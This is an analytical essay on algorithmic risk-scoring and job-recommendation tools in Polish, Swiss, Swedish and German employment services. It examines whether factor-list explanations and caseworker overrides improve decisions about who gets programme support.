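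The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. This resembles earlier findings on feature-based explanations, which typically do not improve decisions, according to the same paper's summary of research that includes a 2022 meta-analysis.

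GPT-4o was right only about 67% to 76% of the time on these tasks, and newer models are far more capable. Following a better model's advice would be safer, but the improvement might not help people recognise the remaining errors, and more fluent prose could make those errors more convincing.

*Is That Clear?* also reports that both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask a language model follow-up questions. The finding may not apply to questions a caseworker asks a jobseeker. If it does, a polished paragraph about Elena could be worse than a bare list, because it might discourage her caseworker from asking her questions, which is how the caseworker learned about the missing shifts.

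### What German caseworkers asked for

The German employment service, by contrast, has consulted caseworkers while its tool is still a prototype. The tool recommends jobs and does not calculate a risk of long-term unemployment. It predicts how likely a jobseeker is to be hired for a particular position, how long the job would last and what it would pay.

Bauer and colleagues interviewed caseworkers from several parts of the service, including those who work with long-term unemployed people, and showed them two fictional employment histories with the model's top five job recommendations for each. The caseworkers generally found the higher-ranked jobs plausible and were open to using such a tool. They wanted to know where the suggestions came from, and they worried that jobseekers might take a recommendation as binding or dismiss it as irrelevant.

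The project proposes to keep the recommendations non-binding and to design explanations for both the counsellor and the jobseeker. It borrows this approach from shared decision-making in medicine, where doctor and patient weigh the options together. A counsellor would go through the reasons with the jobseeker and ask whether the suggestion makes sense. For a risk score, this would have an advantage over an explanation shown only to the caseworker, because the jobseeker is often the only person who knows that a record is false. But the discussion takes time, and some jobseekers may not feel free to contradict the person who decides on their support.

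The planned system includes training for caseworkers, continuous feedback loops and permanent contact points for problems, but the project has not yet evaluated the system's effects. The interviews show what caseworkers would accept, but not what would help them catch errors. The two can conflict. In a survey experiment cited by Bauer and colleagues, German caseworkers preferred non-binding systems with comprehensible output and clear time savings, whereas a compulsory first assessment would take up their time at every meeting. Evaluators could put false entries into invented work histories, have actors play the jobseekers, and compare how many errors caseworkers find when they read the explanation on their own and when they go through it with the jobseeker.

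## The authority, time and incentives to override a score

Premise 3 requires that a caseworker who spots an error can and will act on it. She needs the authority to override, the time to find out which category is right and the skill to judge it, and she must not expect to suffer for trying. A service can grant some of these without the others. Polish caseworkers had the authority for five years but rarely used it. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers with wide discretion responded to a forecast in nearly the opposite way from what was intended.

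### The Polish points system

Between 2014 and 2019, every Polish job centre had to use a scoring tool from the Ministry of Labour and Social Policy that sorted jobseekers into three profiles according to their supposed "employment potential". The tool did not predict long-term unemployment or any other outcome. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traced its development through ministry documents and interviews. Civil servants and job-centre staff agreed on the questions and an initial set of points through discussion. A statistician then adjusted the formula to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. In 2015 the ministry quietly changed these targets to 15%, 70% and 15%.

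The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from the register, and the caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant less potential. The maximum total was 155. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third.

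Under these rules, Elena would start with six points, five for being over 50 and one for being a woman. Suppose she said that she had registered mainly for health insurance (4 points), that she would not have registered if she had been insured some other way (4 points), and that she had no chance of finding work unless the job centre found it for her (7 points). If her other answers scored nothing, she would have 21 points and be in the first profile. If she also said that she had not prepared a CV in the past month, she would get four more points and move to the second profile.

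The profile determined what help she could apply for. The shares in the table come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), and they show far more people in the third profile than the ministry had planned.

| Profile | Share of jobseekers | What it gave access to |
|---|---|---|
| First (highest potential) | 2% | Mainly job placement; training or a business start-up subsidy if the job centre considered it justified |
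| Second | 65% | The widest range, including counselling, training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs, with sanctions for not cooperating |
| Third (lowest potential) | 33% | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that few job centres offered; free health insurance with no duty to look for work |

Jobseekers had no right of appeal, so a caseworker's override was their main protection against a wrong profile. Caseworkers had a ministry handbook that explained what the questions were meant to reveal and which attitudes counted as good. But they could not see the formula the software applied, and the ministry refused to publish it. The ministry also advised caseworkers to hide the questionnaire and its possible answers from jobseekers, because it thought they would lie to get a better profile.

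### How often caseworkers changed a profile

Caseworkers could replace the profile the software suggested. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites early ministry data in which they did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had used the option at least once. The two figures are compatible, because if each caseworker had profiled 234 people, the average caseload in 2014, the rate would mean between one and two overrides per caseworker on average, or about three for each caseworker who overrode at all. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the rate for the whole system below 4%.

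So few overrides would make sense only if the tool was nearly always right, which is hard to believe when its designers never estimated anyone's chances of finding work. If one profile in ten was wrong, caseworkers who overrode 0.58% of profiles corrected at most 5.8% of the errors. That is about the same share as in the hypothetical Office B, where overrides were barely better than random. At an override rate of 4%, they would have corrected at most 40% of the errors, and only if every override was right.

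Caseworkers left the profiles alone even though many saw little value in the tool. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job-centre staff said it was useless in their everyday work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022) also found that caseworkers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it.

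Overriding a profile in Poland took effort and attracted attention, even without a manager's ban of the kind the EDPS describes. The caseworker had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software warned that it recorded every change. Accepting the profile required no justification. Sweden and Austria also attached conditions to overrides, through Swedish rules on departing from a recommendation and an Austrian duty to give reasons.

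Caseworkers also had little time to discover that a profile was wrong. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. That leaves at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions, which suggests that caseworkers did not ask all of them. Many interviews took place in shared offices, where a jobseeker might not want to mention an illness or a criminal record.

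Caseworkers could benefit from leaving someone in the third profile. They saw people in the second profile as often as once a week, but those in the third as rarely as twice a year. One told the researchers that not having to take care of them was a big plus. Many caseworkers believed that people in the third profile had registered only for health insurance and did not want help, so they may have seen no error to correct. Job centres with better results also received extra money, which they could pay as staff bonuses. One manager told employees to give training to motivated people from the first profile, because they were almost certain to complete it, and called this "picking raisins".

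### Steering the score through the answers

The override rate doesn't measure all the influence Polish caseworkers had, because they could also affect a profile before the software produced it. Some read the questions out as written, others reworded them, and some skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. If a jobseeker was willing to commute three hours a day, but only for good pay, the caseworker had to decide whether that counted as willingness.

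One question asked why the person found it difficult to take up work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One caseworker ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if the main obstacle seemed to be the lack of an address, and a lack of job-search and self-presentation skills if it seemed to be hygiene. Another approach was to keep asking until the person mentioned a problem that was on the form, such as poor health. Yet another was to decide that a homeless person belonged in the third profile and make sure they ended up there, whatever the score.

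According to HIIG, many staff treated the computer's result as final, some used it as one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted the profile to match what the jobseeker wanted.

Whether this is oversight or evasion depends partly on whether the caseworker would have ticked the same answer if it had no effect on the profile. If Elena's caseworker corrected the entry for her recent work, he would be fixing a misleading record, which is the purpose of oversight. The caseworker who ticks "too much competition" for a homeless man may be doing her best with a poor form. But a caseworker who chooses the profile first and picks answers to produce it is evading the system.

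Evasion can still lead to a better decision. Suppose a caseworker knows that a woman would benefit from training and slants one answer to keep her out of the third profile. She gets the help she needs, and the caseworker avoids the written justification. But another caseworker can use the same method to move a tiresome client into the third profile and see less of him. The two records look alike because neither contains an override or a reason, and neither jobseeker can see which answers the caseworker ticked.

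Steering therefore gives caseworkers influence, but it should not count as meaningful oversight, even if some of it helped people, because the service cannot find out whether it did more good than harm. If the tool learns from past cases, the false answers would also distort the data used to train the next version.

Factor lists could make it easier for caseworkers to change answers to get the profile they want. A Polish caseworker who wanted a different profile had to guess which answers mattered most. A factor list could have shown her which answer to change.

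### Four kinds of obstacle

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected the conditions in which they work. Her framework, which she applies to the Polish tool, has four types of factor: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Some of the Polish evidence fits more than one type.

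| Type of factor | What discouraged or distorted overrides in Poland | Could a factor list have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The ministry wanted uniform decisions and could inspect every override | No |
| Organisation | Large caseloads, very short interviews, reluctant managers and bonuses for good results | Slightly, by showing which answer to check first |
| Professionalism | Caseworkers differed in whether they saw the decision as theirs or the computer's | Perhaps, by giving them grounds to disagree |
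| Technology | A hidden formula, a fixed set of answers and a warning about changes | Yes for the formula, no for the rest |

The policy factors help explain why the ministry allowed overrides but made them unattractive. Local job centres did not answer to the ministry, and it could not give them direct orders about whom to help. It saw the tool as a way to regain some control, and in 2015 it reported that the tool had significantly reduced variation between employees' decisions. Frequent overrides would have brought that variation back, so a ministry with this aim has little reason to make overriding easy, however good the explanations are.

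The framework does not show how much each factor mattered. All job centres had the same software and national rules, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the green warning or the written justification. A trial could have removed the justification for a random group of caseworkers and counted how many more profiles they changed than other caseworkers did.

The courts did more than the caseworkers to stop the tool. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation, sued the ministry and won access to the scoring rules in 2016. It also persuaded the Human Rights Commissioner to take the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the tool was unconstitutional because the list of personal data it used was in a ministerial regulation and should have been in an act of parliament. The Supreme Audit Office separately criticised the exclusion of the third profile from most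 programmes as discriminatory. The government withdrew the tool in 2019. Better human oversight would not have resolved the tribunal's objection, which was procedural.

### A forecast that shifted effort the wrong way

In Poland, the consequences of an override were fairly visible. An experiment in Fribourg suggests that a tool can also change caseworkers' incentives without anyone intending it.

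The canton's employment service tried out a tool that forecast how many days each new jobseeker would stay unemployed. It was meant to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment so that caseworkers could help them early. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analysed 3,183 jobseekers who registered with 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014.

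At the first meeting, the caseworker assessed factors including the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence and job applications, and the tool combined these assessments with administrative records. The caseworker also recorded her own forecast before the software showed her the tool's forecast, on a coloured "barometer", for a randomly selected half of her cases. Because each caseworker had cases with and without the tool's forecast, differences between caseworkers or offices cannot easily explain the results. This design is much stronger than that of the Portuguese-language experiment, which randomised only six centres.

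Caseworkers in the experiment saw a forecast with no list of factors or other reasons for it, and they had no recommended category to override. The results show how caseworkers may use a score when they are free to act on it, but not whether explanations work.

Caseworkers who saw a forecast of 90 days or less were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. Those who saw a long forecast did not give the jobseeker noticeably more attention. The forecasts had little effect on sanctions, programme places or the number of applications caseworkers required. Jobseekers with short forecasts also lowered the wage they said they would accept, and more of them left unemployment for a job within three and twelve months. Their later earnings were no lower, and they were no more likely to return to unemployment. The extra attention seems to have helped, but it went to people the service had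 not meant to prioritise.

The tool's forecasts were very poor. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3%. When the tool predicted that one person would be unemployed for 100 days longer than another, the actual difference averaged about four days. The caseworkers were therefore directing their effort towards people who had a favourable label but were hardly more likely than anyone else to find work soon.

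The caseworkers' skill was limited too. They did better than the tool, but they underestimated the length of unemployment by more, 82 days on average compared with 65. They could not have worked out the right forecast just from a reason to doubt the tool.

### The forecast as a benchmark for blame

Seeing the forecast changed caseworkers' beliefs only modestly. Arni and Körtner could measure this in the 1,174 cases where caseworkers gave a second forecast about three months later. By then, the caseworkers had also learned a lot about the jobseeker in other ways. If the forecast had little effect on their beliefs, something else may explain why it changed their actions.

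Arni and Körtner think it was the fear of blame. Swiss supervisors monitor results such as how quickly people find work and how many become long-term unemployed, and discuss them with caseworkers. A caseworker whose client stays unemployed for five months can normally say that the case was difficult, but that is harder if the tool forecast two months. A short forecast therefore becomes a benchmark she has to meet, whereas she has an excuse in advance if the forecast is long.

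In their model, the supervisor blames the caseworker if unemployment lasts longer than κp days, where p is the forecast and κ is how lenient the supervisor is. The caseworker expects it to last b days without extra effort, and an effort of e shortens it by that proportion. To avoid blame, she needs an effort of at least

e = 1 − κp / b

Suppose the supervisor allows exactly the forecast time, so κ is 1, and the caseworker expects 100 days. If the forecast is 80 days, she has to shorten the period by 20%, and if it is 60 days, by 40%. If it is 150 days, she needs no extra effort. But if she expects 300 days and the forecast is 60, she would have to shorten the period by 80%, and she may decide that she will be blamed whatever she does. The model therefore predicts the most extra effort where the forecast is short and the caseworker also expects a fairly short period, which is where meetings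 increased most.

Research on American bail judges describes the opposite effect. As Arni and Körtner summarise it, judges who follow an algorithm's recommendation have some protection from blame if the defendant reoffends. A forecast, by contrast, can expose people to blame when their results fall short of it. The Polish profiles worked more like recommendations, because caseworkers did not have to justify accepting them.

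### Other ways to read the Fribourg results

The Polish manager who picked raisins was openly cream-skimming, which means concentrating on the people most likely to succeed. Arni and Körtner think caseworkers in Fribourg probably were not, because those who did not see the tool's forecast held no more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly. If they had preferred easy cases, they could have favoured them without the tool.

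This argument is good but not conclusive, because a caseworker may be unsure which cases are easy until a second opinion agrees with hers. She would then concentrate on people for whom both forecasts were short, as the blame model also predicts.

The short forecast may also have encouraged caseworkers. A caseworker who reads "two months" may think a quick result is possible, arrange another meeting soon and urge the jobseeker to accept a lower wage, even if she isn't thinking about her supervisor.

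The blame model depends on supervisors being able to see the forecasts, but the experiment did not vary whether they could. Arni and Körtner also developed the model to explain the results, so its fit with them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. A new trial could test the model by showing some forecasts only to the caseworker and others to her supervisor as well. If blame is the motive, the extra meetings should mostly occur in the second group. The reason for the shift in effort is not yet established. The shift itself is fairly well established, although it appeared in only one of the four kinds of caseworker behaviour that the study measured.

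Time was a problem in Fribourg too. Caseworkers found the questionnaire cumbersome and repetitive, and they largely refused to complete it until supervisors made it almost compulsory. The questionnaire included a step meant to prevent automation bias, in which caseworkers recorded their own forecast before seeing the tool's.

### What an explanation can change

An override may have different consequences for the caseworker than for the jobseeker. If changing a right category harms jobseekers as much as leaving a wrong one in place, an override is justified when the tool's category is more likely wrong than right. But suppose the caseworker expects five times as much trouble for changing a right category as for leaving a wrong one in place. If she wants to minimise her own trouble, she will override only when she is more than 83% sure that the category is wrong.

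Suppose a factor list draws her attention to an odd entry, and such entries are ten times as common when the category is wrong as when it is right. The chance that the category is wrong then rises from 17% to about 67%. She should override the category for the jobseeker's sake, but she still has a reason not to. The explanation fully satisfies premise 2 without changing the decision.

A factor list might make it easier for a caseworker to override a score by giving her something specific to write down. "The register shows six months of work, but the employer gave her no shifts" is easier to defend than a general feeling that the score is wrong. The list could also make overriding harder. If the file contains six reasons for the tool's category, a caseworker who rejects the category may feel she has to answer all six, while one who accepts it can point to them. Neither the Polish research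 nor the Fribourg experiment tested which effect is larger.

A list can also save a caseworker time by showing which record to check, but only if she has some time to use it. In a four-minute interview with 16 questions to fill in, even reading the list would mean skipping something else. And if her manager has forbidden overrides, she can't override the score even with a list.

Services can deal with some of these obstacles. They could ask caseworkers to give reasons for a random sample of the risk categories they accept, as well as for overrides, so that caseworkers can't count on avoiding scrutiny by agreeing with the tool. Writing and reading these reasons takes time, and a service that asks for them without reducing caseloads may improve the incentives but leave caseworkers less time to question scores.

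These obstacles can also distort tests of explanations. Where caseworkers get in trouble for overriding scores, their decisions might not change even if the explanations helped them spot every error. Evaluators should therefore also ask caseworkers, in confidence, which categories they think are wrong. If caseworkers can identify the errors but don't correct them, a better explanation is unlikely to help.

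## Whether overrides improve who gets help

Polish caseworkers almost never overrode their tool, but Swedish caseworkers often overrode theirs. In 2022 they rejected more than half of its recommendations to put someone in a programme. Sweden is therefore a good place to test premise 4, that overrides improve decisions. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, found that these overrides made decisions slightly worse on average.

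### The Swedish tool

Arbetsförmedlingen, the Swedish employment service, introduced its tool in 2020, mainly to decide who should get job-search assistance from private providers. The tool predicts a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months, so a high score means a low risk of long-term unemployment.

The tool uses 26 inputs. Some are jobseekers' own answers about their background and the work they want, and others are the service's records of their earlier unemployment. The rest are statistics about their postcode area, such as its unemployment rate and median income. The developers could use only variables held in a single database, so the tool relied heavily on postcodes and could not distinguish well between people from the same area.

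*Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of how the service explains its decisions to jobseekers, describes the model as a neural network trained on 1.1 million profiles from a ten-year period. The model estimated probabilities for 14 future employment statuses, and the score was the sum of two of these, both for employment within six months. Rambjer warns against reading the sum as an exact probability.

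The model left out how long the current spell of unemployment had lasted, and the thresholds compensated for this. In late 2022, anyone with a score below 0.2 got a recommendation for intensive support, such as training or a language course. Everyone above 0.2 was to search independently for the first 180 days. After that, the upper threshold rose with time, so a person with a score of 0.3 would eventually move from independent search to job-search assistance with the same score.

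The service put the tool's accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random classification. When staff checked case files by hand, 20 to 25% contained a note about a job or full-time studies that the registers had missed. The model had therefore learned from records that counted some successes as failures, which partly explains its limited accuracy.

Arbetsförmedlingen's *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna* describes how the service replaced the matching programme with a new version in April 2023. The service also replaced the model with one that includes time unemployed as an input and has an accuracy of 74.9%. *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (Lund, 2026) reported on 5 November that Sweden's data protection authority had opened a review of how the service uses AI to assess jobseekers for the programme. The authority will examine whether this use is legal and whether jobseekers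 knew about it, according to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026).

### When caseworkers could depart from a recommendation

In 2022 the rules for an override depended on its direction. The service paid private providers for job-search assistance and tightly restricted access to it. The percentages below come from Rambjer's counts of recommendations and decisions.

| Tool's recommendation | Caseworker's decision | Rule in 2022 | Share overridden this way |
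|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | Intensive support | Caseworker free to decide | 9% |
| Intensive support | Independent search | Caseworker free to decide | 74% |
| Job-search assistance | Either of the others | Caseworker had to record a reason | 68% |
| Either of the others | Job-search assistance | A committee had to approve | 0% |

The committee rule seems to have effectively banned overrides. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* cites interviews indicating that caseworkers were reluctant to ask the responsible working group for exceptions because it rarely granted them. Having to record a reason did not have this effect, although a similar requirement may have discouraged caseworkers in Poland from overriding. Since April 2023, Swedish caseworkers have been able to override any recommendation without approval.

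Caseworkers showed little sign of automation bias where they were free to decide. They saw only the recommendations, not the scores. Yet people just below the threshold for a programme were about as likely to enter one as people just above it, so the recommendation seems to have made no difference in borderline cases.

Some of these overrides may not have been decisions. The service did not record assignments in a single variable, so Rambjer had to infer many of them from what happened next. Rambjer counted a case as an override when the tool recommended intensive support and the person did not start a programme within three months, even if the person had found a job while waiting for a place.

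### Helping those at highest risk or those who gain most

The Swedish government wants the service both to prioritise people at high risk of long-term unemployment and to get more people into work. These aims can conflict even if every risk score is correct.

Suppose a service has one place left on a training course. Elena's risk of long-term unemployment is 57% after her caseworker's correction. Tomas, another fictional jobseeker, has a risk of 80%, but the course would help him only a little because a serious illness often keeps him from attending.

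| | Risk without the course | Risk with the course | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Elena | 57% | 37% | 20 points |

A tool that ranks people by risk recommends Tomas for the course ahead of Elena. If his caseworker overrides it and the place goes to Elena, Tomas loses a small chance of avoiding long-term unemployment and Elena gains a much larger one. Over 100 such pairs, the overrides would prevent 20 cases instead of five. If the aim is to get people into work, the caseworker would be right to override the tool, even though both scores were correct. If the aim is to help whoever is worst off, the place should go to Tomas.

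Rambjer combines the two aims in a formula. In terms of this example, it is:

value of a place = α × risk + (1 − α) × reduction in risk

Here α is the weight the service puts on need, from 0 to 1. With these numbers, Elena should get the place if α is below about 0.39, and Tomas if it is higher.

Ranking by risk serves both aims only if people at higher risk always gain at least as much from the programme as people at lower risk. This is roughly true of bail, because detention prevents the most crime among the defendants most likely to commit it. Rambjer notes that earlier studies of employment programmes generally found larger gains among people at higher risk, but these are averages over broad groups. Many pairs like Tomas and Elena could still exist, and a caseworker who recognises them could choose better than a ranking based on a perfect forecast of risk.

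### The outcome nobody sees

To find out whether Swedish caseworkers sent the neediest people to programmes, Rambjer had to know how each person would have fared without one. Nobody can observe this for people who went to a programme. If someone takes a course and finds a job in five months, the records do not show whether they would have found it anyway. Economists call this the selective labels problem because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes are known.

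Leaving the programme participants out of the comparison would not solve the problem. Caseworkers may have chosen them for reasons missing from the data, such as how they came across in the meeting, so people with the same score who searched alone may have had better prospects.

Rambjer avoided this problem with the method Angelova and colleagues used to study bail judges. The method works here because jobseekers booked a time for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker would take it, so the choice of caseworker was close to random. Jobseekers' characteristics explained 23% of the variation in their scores, but almost none of the variation in how readily their caseworkers assigned programmes.

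Rambjer estimated what the employment rate would have been if everyone the tool would have left to search for work alone had done so. Caseworkers sent some of these people to programmes, and some caseworkers did so much more often than others. For example, if caseworkers who left 80% of the group to search alone saw 60% of those people find work, and caseworkers who left 90% alone saw 58% find work, then extending a line through these two points to 100% gives an estimated employment rate of 56%. The line can be extended this way because each group of caseworkers met similar people. Rambjer repeated this for many thresholds, so that each caseworker could be compared with a version of the tool that left the same share of people alone.

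The method works regardless of how effective the programmes are, but it assumes that the line has the right shape beyond the range of caseworkers observed. This risk is fairly small, because individual caseworkers left between 71% and 97% of their clients to search alone. Rambjer also tried a method that needs no line and assumes the best or the worst about every unseen outcome, but the resulting range was too wide to distinguish the caseworkers' performance from the tool's.

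### What the overrides changed

The study covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Its main measure is the share of people left to search independently who found full-time work within six months. If two decision-makers leave the same number of people to search independently, the one with the higher rate has better reserved programmes for people who would not have found work without them.

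On this measure, caseworkers scored 1.3 percentage points lower than the tool would have. For every 1,000 people they left to search alone, about 13 fewer found work than if the tool had chosen. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool.

This gap doesn't show in the raw averages. Of the people caseworkers left to search alone, 56.5% found work, and an estimated 56.6% of those the tool would have left alone would have done so. But caseworkers left 87.4% of people to search alone, while the tool would have left 91%. Because caseworkers were more selective, the people they left alone should have found work noticeably more often.

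The tool's recommendations beat a random allocation by only 1.8 points, and the caseworkers' decisions beat one by 0.5. (One sentence in the paper puts caseworkers half a point below random, but its table and other figures imply half a point above.) The agency's thresholds, which adjusted for time unemployed, reduced the margin over a random allocation almost as much as the overrides did. Without that adjustment, the model's ranking would have beaten a random allocation by 2.8 points. The adjustment gave more places to people who had already been unemployed for a long time and fewer to new jobseekers at high risk.

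A fall in this measure would be acceptable if caseworkers had given places to people like Elena instead of people like Tomas, because total employment would then have risen. To check whether it rose, Rambjer compared jobseekers whose caseworkers often overrode the tool in other cases with jobseekers whose caseworkers rarely did. Compared with no overrides, the average override rate of 13.5% was associated with full-time employment within six months that was 1.4 percentage points lower, and with earnings about 3% lower over the first six and twelve months.

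The effect on employment within twelve months was about half as large and could be due to chance. This matters because people on a course have less time to look for work, and the course's benefits may come later. Rambjer could not follow most people beyond a year. But excluding people who were still in a programme barely changed the result, and most of the early loss came from which people caseworkers chose for programmes rather than how many. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the overrides did harm in the short run, and no evidence that they helped.

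The study also leaves out people under 25, people sent to special programmes after long unemployment, and everyone who registered at a local office, often because they needed a translator or had no electronic ID. A caseworker's judgement may help more in such cases than in a remote meeting with someone who registered online.

### Why caseworkers overrode the tool

These results do not show that the caseworkers were bad at predicting who would find work. They had to give a reason whenever they rejected a recommendation for job-search assistance, and Rambjer compared the outcomes of the people left to search alone, grouped by reason. The employment rates below are approximate. If the caseworkers had chosen these people at random, about 56% would have found work.

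| Recorded reason | People | In full-time work within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Already had some work or would start a job soon | 1,164 | 79% |
| Had a high chance of finding work | 502 | 62% |
| Already had help from a transition organisation, run by employers and unions | 295 | 39% |
| Sat on a company's board | 448 | 38% |
| Declined the offer | 195 | 24% |

In the first two rows, caseworkers knew or predicted something useful that the tool had missed. In the other three, they overrode the tool for reasons other than a forecast. Service guidelines excluded board members and people with help from a transition organisation, whatever their risk. When a jobseeker declined a programme, caseworkers could insist, which might lead to a loss of benefits, but some respected the refusal. All three kinds of override lower Rambjer's measure because they leave people with poor prospects to search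 alone. If the tool's recommendations had been final, some places would have gone to people the guidelines excluded.

Part of the 1.3-point loss may therefore come from caseworkers following rules and respecting jobseekers' wishes. Rambjer prefers the explanation that caseworkers tried to pick the people who would gain most and failed. That would fit the fall in both measures, but nobody recorded which programmes caseworkers expected to work for whom.

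The evidence that caseworkers predict well is also weaker than the 62% suggests. A further breakdown covers only 69 cases in which caseworkers cited a high chance of finding work. Of the people picked by caseworkers whose decisions were generally worse than the tool's, 35% found work, compared with 56% of those picked by the other caseworkers. Neither figure is higher than the random rate, though both are very uncertain.

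More importantly, the reasons cover only about one override in six. The largest group is the roughly 11,000 people whom caseworkers sent to intensive support when the tool would have left them to search alone. Caseworkers did not have to explain these decisions, which could be the result of poor forecasts, misplaced faith in the programmes or something else.

Rambjer suggests learning from the caseworkers who did better than the tool. They overrode it slightly less often than their colleagues (12.2% of cases compared with 13.9%) and were not significantly more experienced. More of their clients found work, but this is partly because Rambjer identified these caseworkers by whether the clients they left to search alone found work. The clients they sent to programmes were less likely than their colleagues' to be in full-time work within a year. They may have been better at seeing who could manage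 alone, but there is no sign that they chose better programmes.

### Natives and immigrants

The overrides also changed who got places, with almost all the extra places going to natives. The tool recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. After the caseworkers' decisions, the shares were 15.3% and 12.7%.

Rambjer considers the tool biased against natives and concludes that caseworkers made the allocation fairer. Rambjer's test compares each group's share of places with its average chance of finding work, and even a perfect tool could fail it. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another would find work on their own, but people with almost no chance of finding it are three times as common in the second group. A tool that reserved its few places for these people would give the second group three times as many places, while the test would allow only 1.2 times as many.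 Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from concentrating help on the people at highest risk.

The overrides reduced employment among natives by about 1.6 points within six months at the average override rate. The estimated fall among immigrants was 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that natives fared worse than immigrants, but they don't support the idea that the extra places helped natives find work.

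Caseworkers also had room to improve on the tool's categories. In an interim report from before the 2023 update, Arbetsförmedlingen compared participants placed at the same level of the matching programme because their prospects were supposedly similar. Older people, people without upper secondary education and people with disabilities did worse than others at the same level, and foreign-born women did worse than foreign-born men. A caseworker who knew this could have corrected for it, but the overrides in Rambjer's study gave additional places mostly to men, which, by the same test, introduced a bias against women.

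### Caseworkers and models as forecasters

The German study *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) directly compared three forecasts of whether a newly unemployed person would find work within about six months: the caseworker's, the jobseeker's own, and one from a random forest trained on the previous year's records. It followed 1,158 people who became unemployed in 2012 and early 2013, and involved no overrides.

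| Forecast | Expected to find work | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% |
| Jobseekers | almost 80% | 63.0% |
| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Just over 53% of the jobseekers found work, almost exactly the share the caseworkers had predicted. The caseworkers were less accurate at predicting which jobseekers would find work, and predicting success for everyone would have been nearly as accurate.

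The best combination of the forecasts predicted work only if both the model and the jobseeker did, and it was right 66.2% of the time. The caseworker's view did not affect the prediction. The researchers built and tested this rule on the same people, so it would probably be a little less accurate for others. Jobseekers evidently knew things about their prospects that were not in the records. A caseworker may add more by asking jobseekers what they know, as Elena's did, than by making his own forecast.

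Rambjer objects that the German study did not correct for selective labels, so if a caseworker predicted a bad outcome and then arranged help that prevented it, her prediction could count as wrong.

Caseworkers do not always forecast worse than models. In Fribourg they did better because the tool was so poor, and in Flanders they had useful information that the risk score missed. Rambjer describes an older Swiss pilot in which Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2006) gave a random group of caseworkers a tool for choosing programmes. These caseworkers often did not follow its recommendations, and their clients' employment did not differ significantly from that of other caseworkers' clients. The pilot therefore could not show whether following the tool would have been better.

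### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates the effect of explanations. Rambjer compared caseworkers against the tool, but did not compare those who saw reasons with those who saw none. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* describes a ranked list of ten factors beside the recommendation, but Rambjer mentions such a list only for the 2023 version, so it is unclear what caseworkers saw in 2022.

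Comparing decisions before and after April 2023 would not answer the question either, because the service changed the model and relaxed the override rules at the same time. Any improvement could have come from better scores or from caseworkers' greater freedom to override them. But the Swedish booking system would make a randomised trial fairly easy. The service could show factor lists to a random half of its central-office caseworkers, then compare employment among their clients with employment among the other caseworkers' clients. With hundreds of caseworkers instead of six job centres, the trial could detect much smaller effects than the Portuguese-language experiment could.

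Even then, a factor list would explain only the risk. To help caseworkers choose between Tomas and Elena, the service would also need to estimate how much each person would gain from a programme. Such estimates are harder to produce than risk scores because they require either randomised trials or very detailed records of who took part and why.

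## When an explanation justifies a decision it did not inform

The Swedish employment service also gave reasons to jobseekers, in letters it sent after the decision. Reasons that arrive so late cannot help a caseworker avoid a mistake, but they can serve as legitimation, which means making a decision or a system look justified without having improved or checked it. This can happen without bad faith, and even when the decision is right.

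### Four tests

The same factor list can help a caseworker catch errors in one office and merely decorate the file in another. Four questions help to tell the difference:

1. Could the explanation have changed the decision? Someone with the power to change it has to see the explanation in time, either before the decision or on appeal.
2. Does it describe the real reasons? These include thresholds and budget limits as well as the score.
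3. Who is it for? A caseworker looking for errors needs different information from a jobseeker, a court or a minister.
4. Would anything be different if plausible random factors replaced the real ones? If caseworkers would make the same decisions and jobseekers the same appeals, the content of the explanation has no effect.

Elena's caseworker saw the factor list before he decided. Its false entry for recent steady work led him to change her category, which improved the decision. A random list would probably have left that entry out. But if the system then sent Elena a letter filled in with the tool's original factors, the letter would misdescribe the decision by listing recent steady work as a factor in it.

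The question about random factors needs an experiment. A service could give caseworkers closed files, some listing the real factors and others listing random ones, and compare how often they override right and wrong risk categories with each kind of list. The random factors would have to look plausible, because caseworkers in the six-centre experiment that Wan and colleagues analysed were less confident when a list contained nothing they seemed to expect. That experiment compared real lists with no lists, so it can't separate the effect of the particular factors from the effect of seeing any list.

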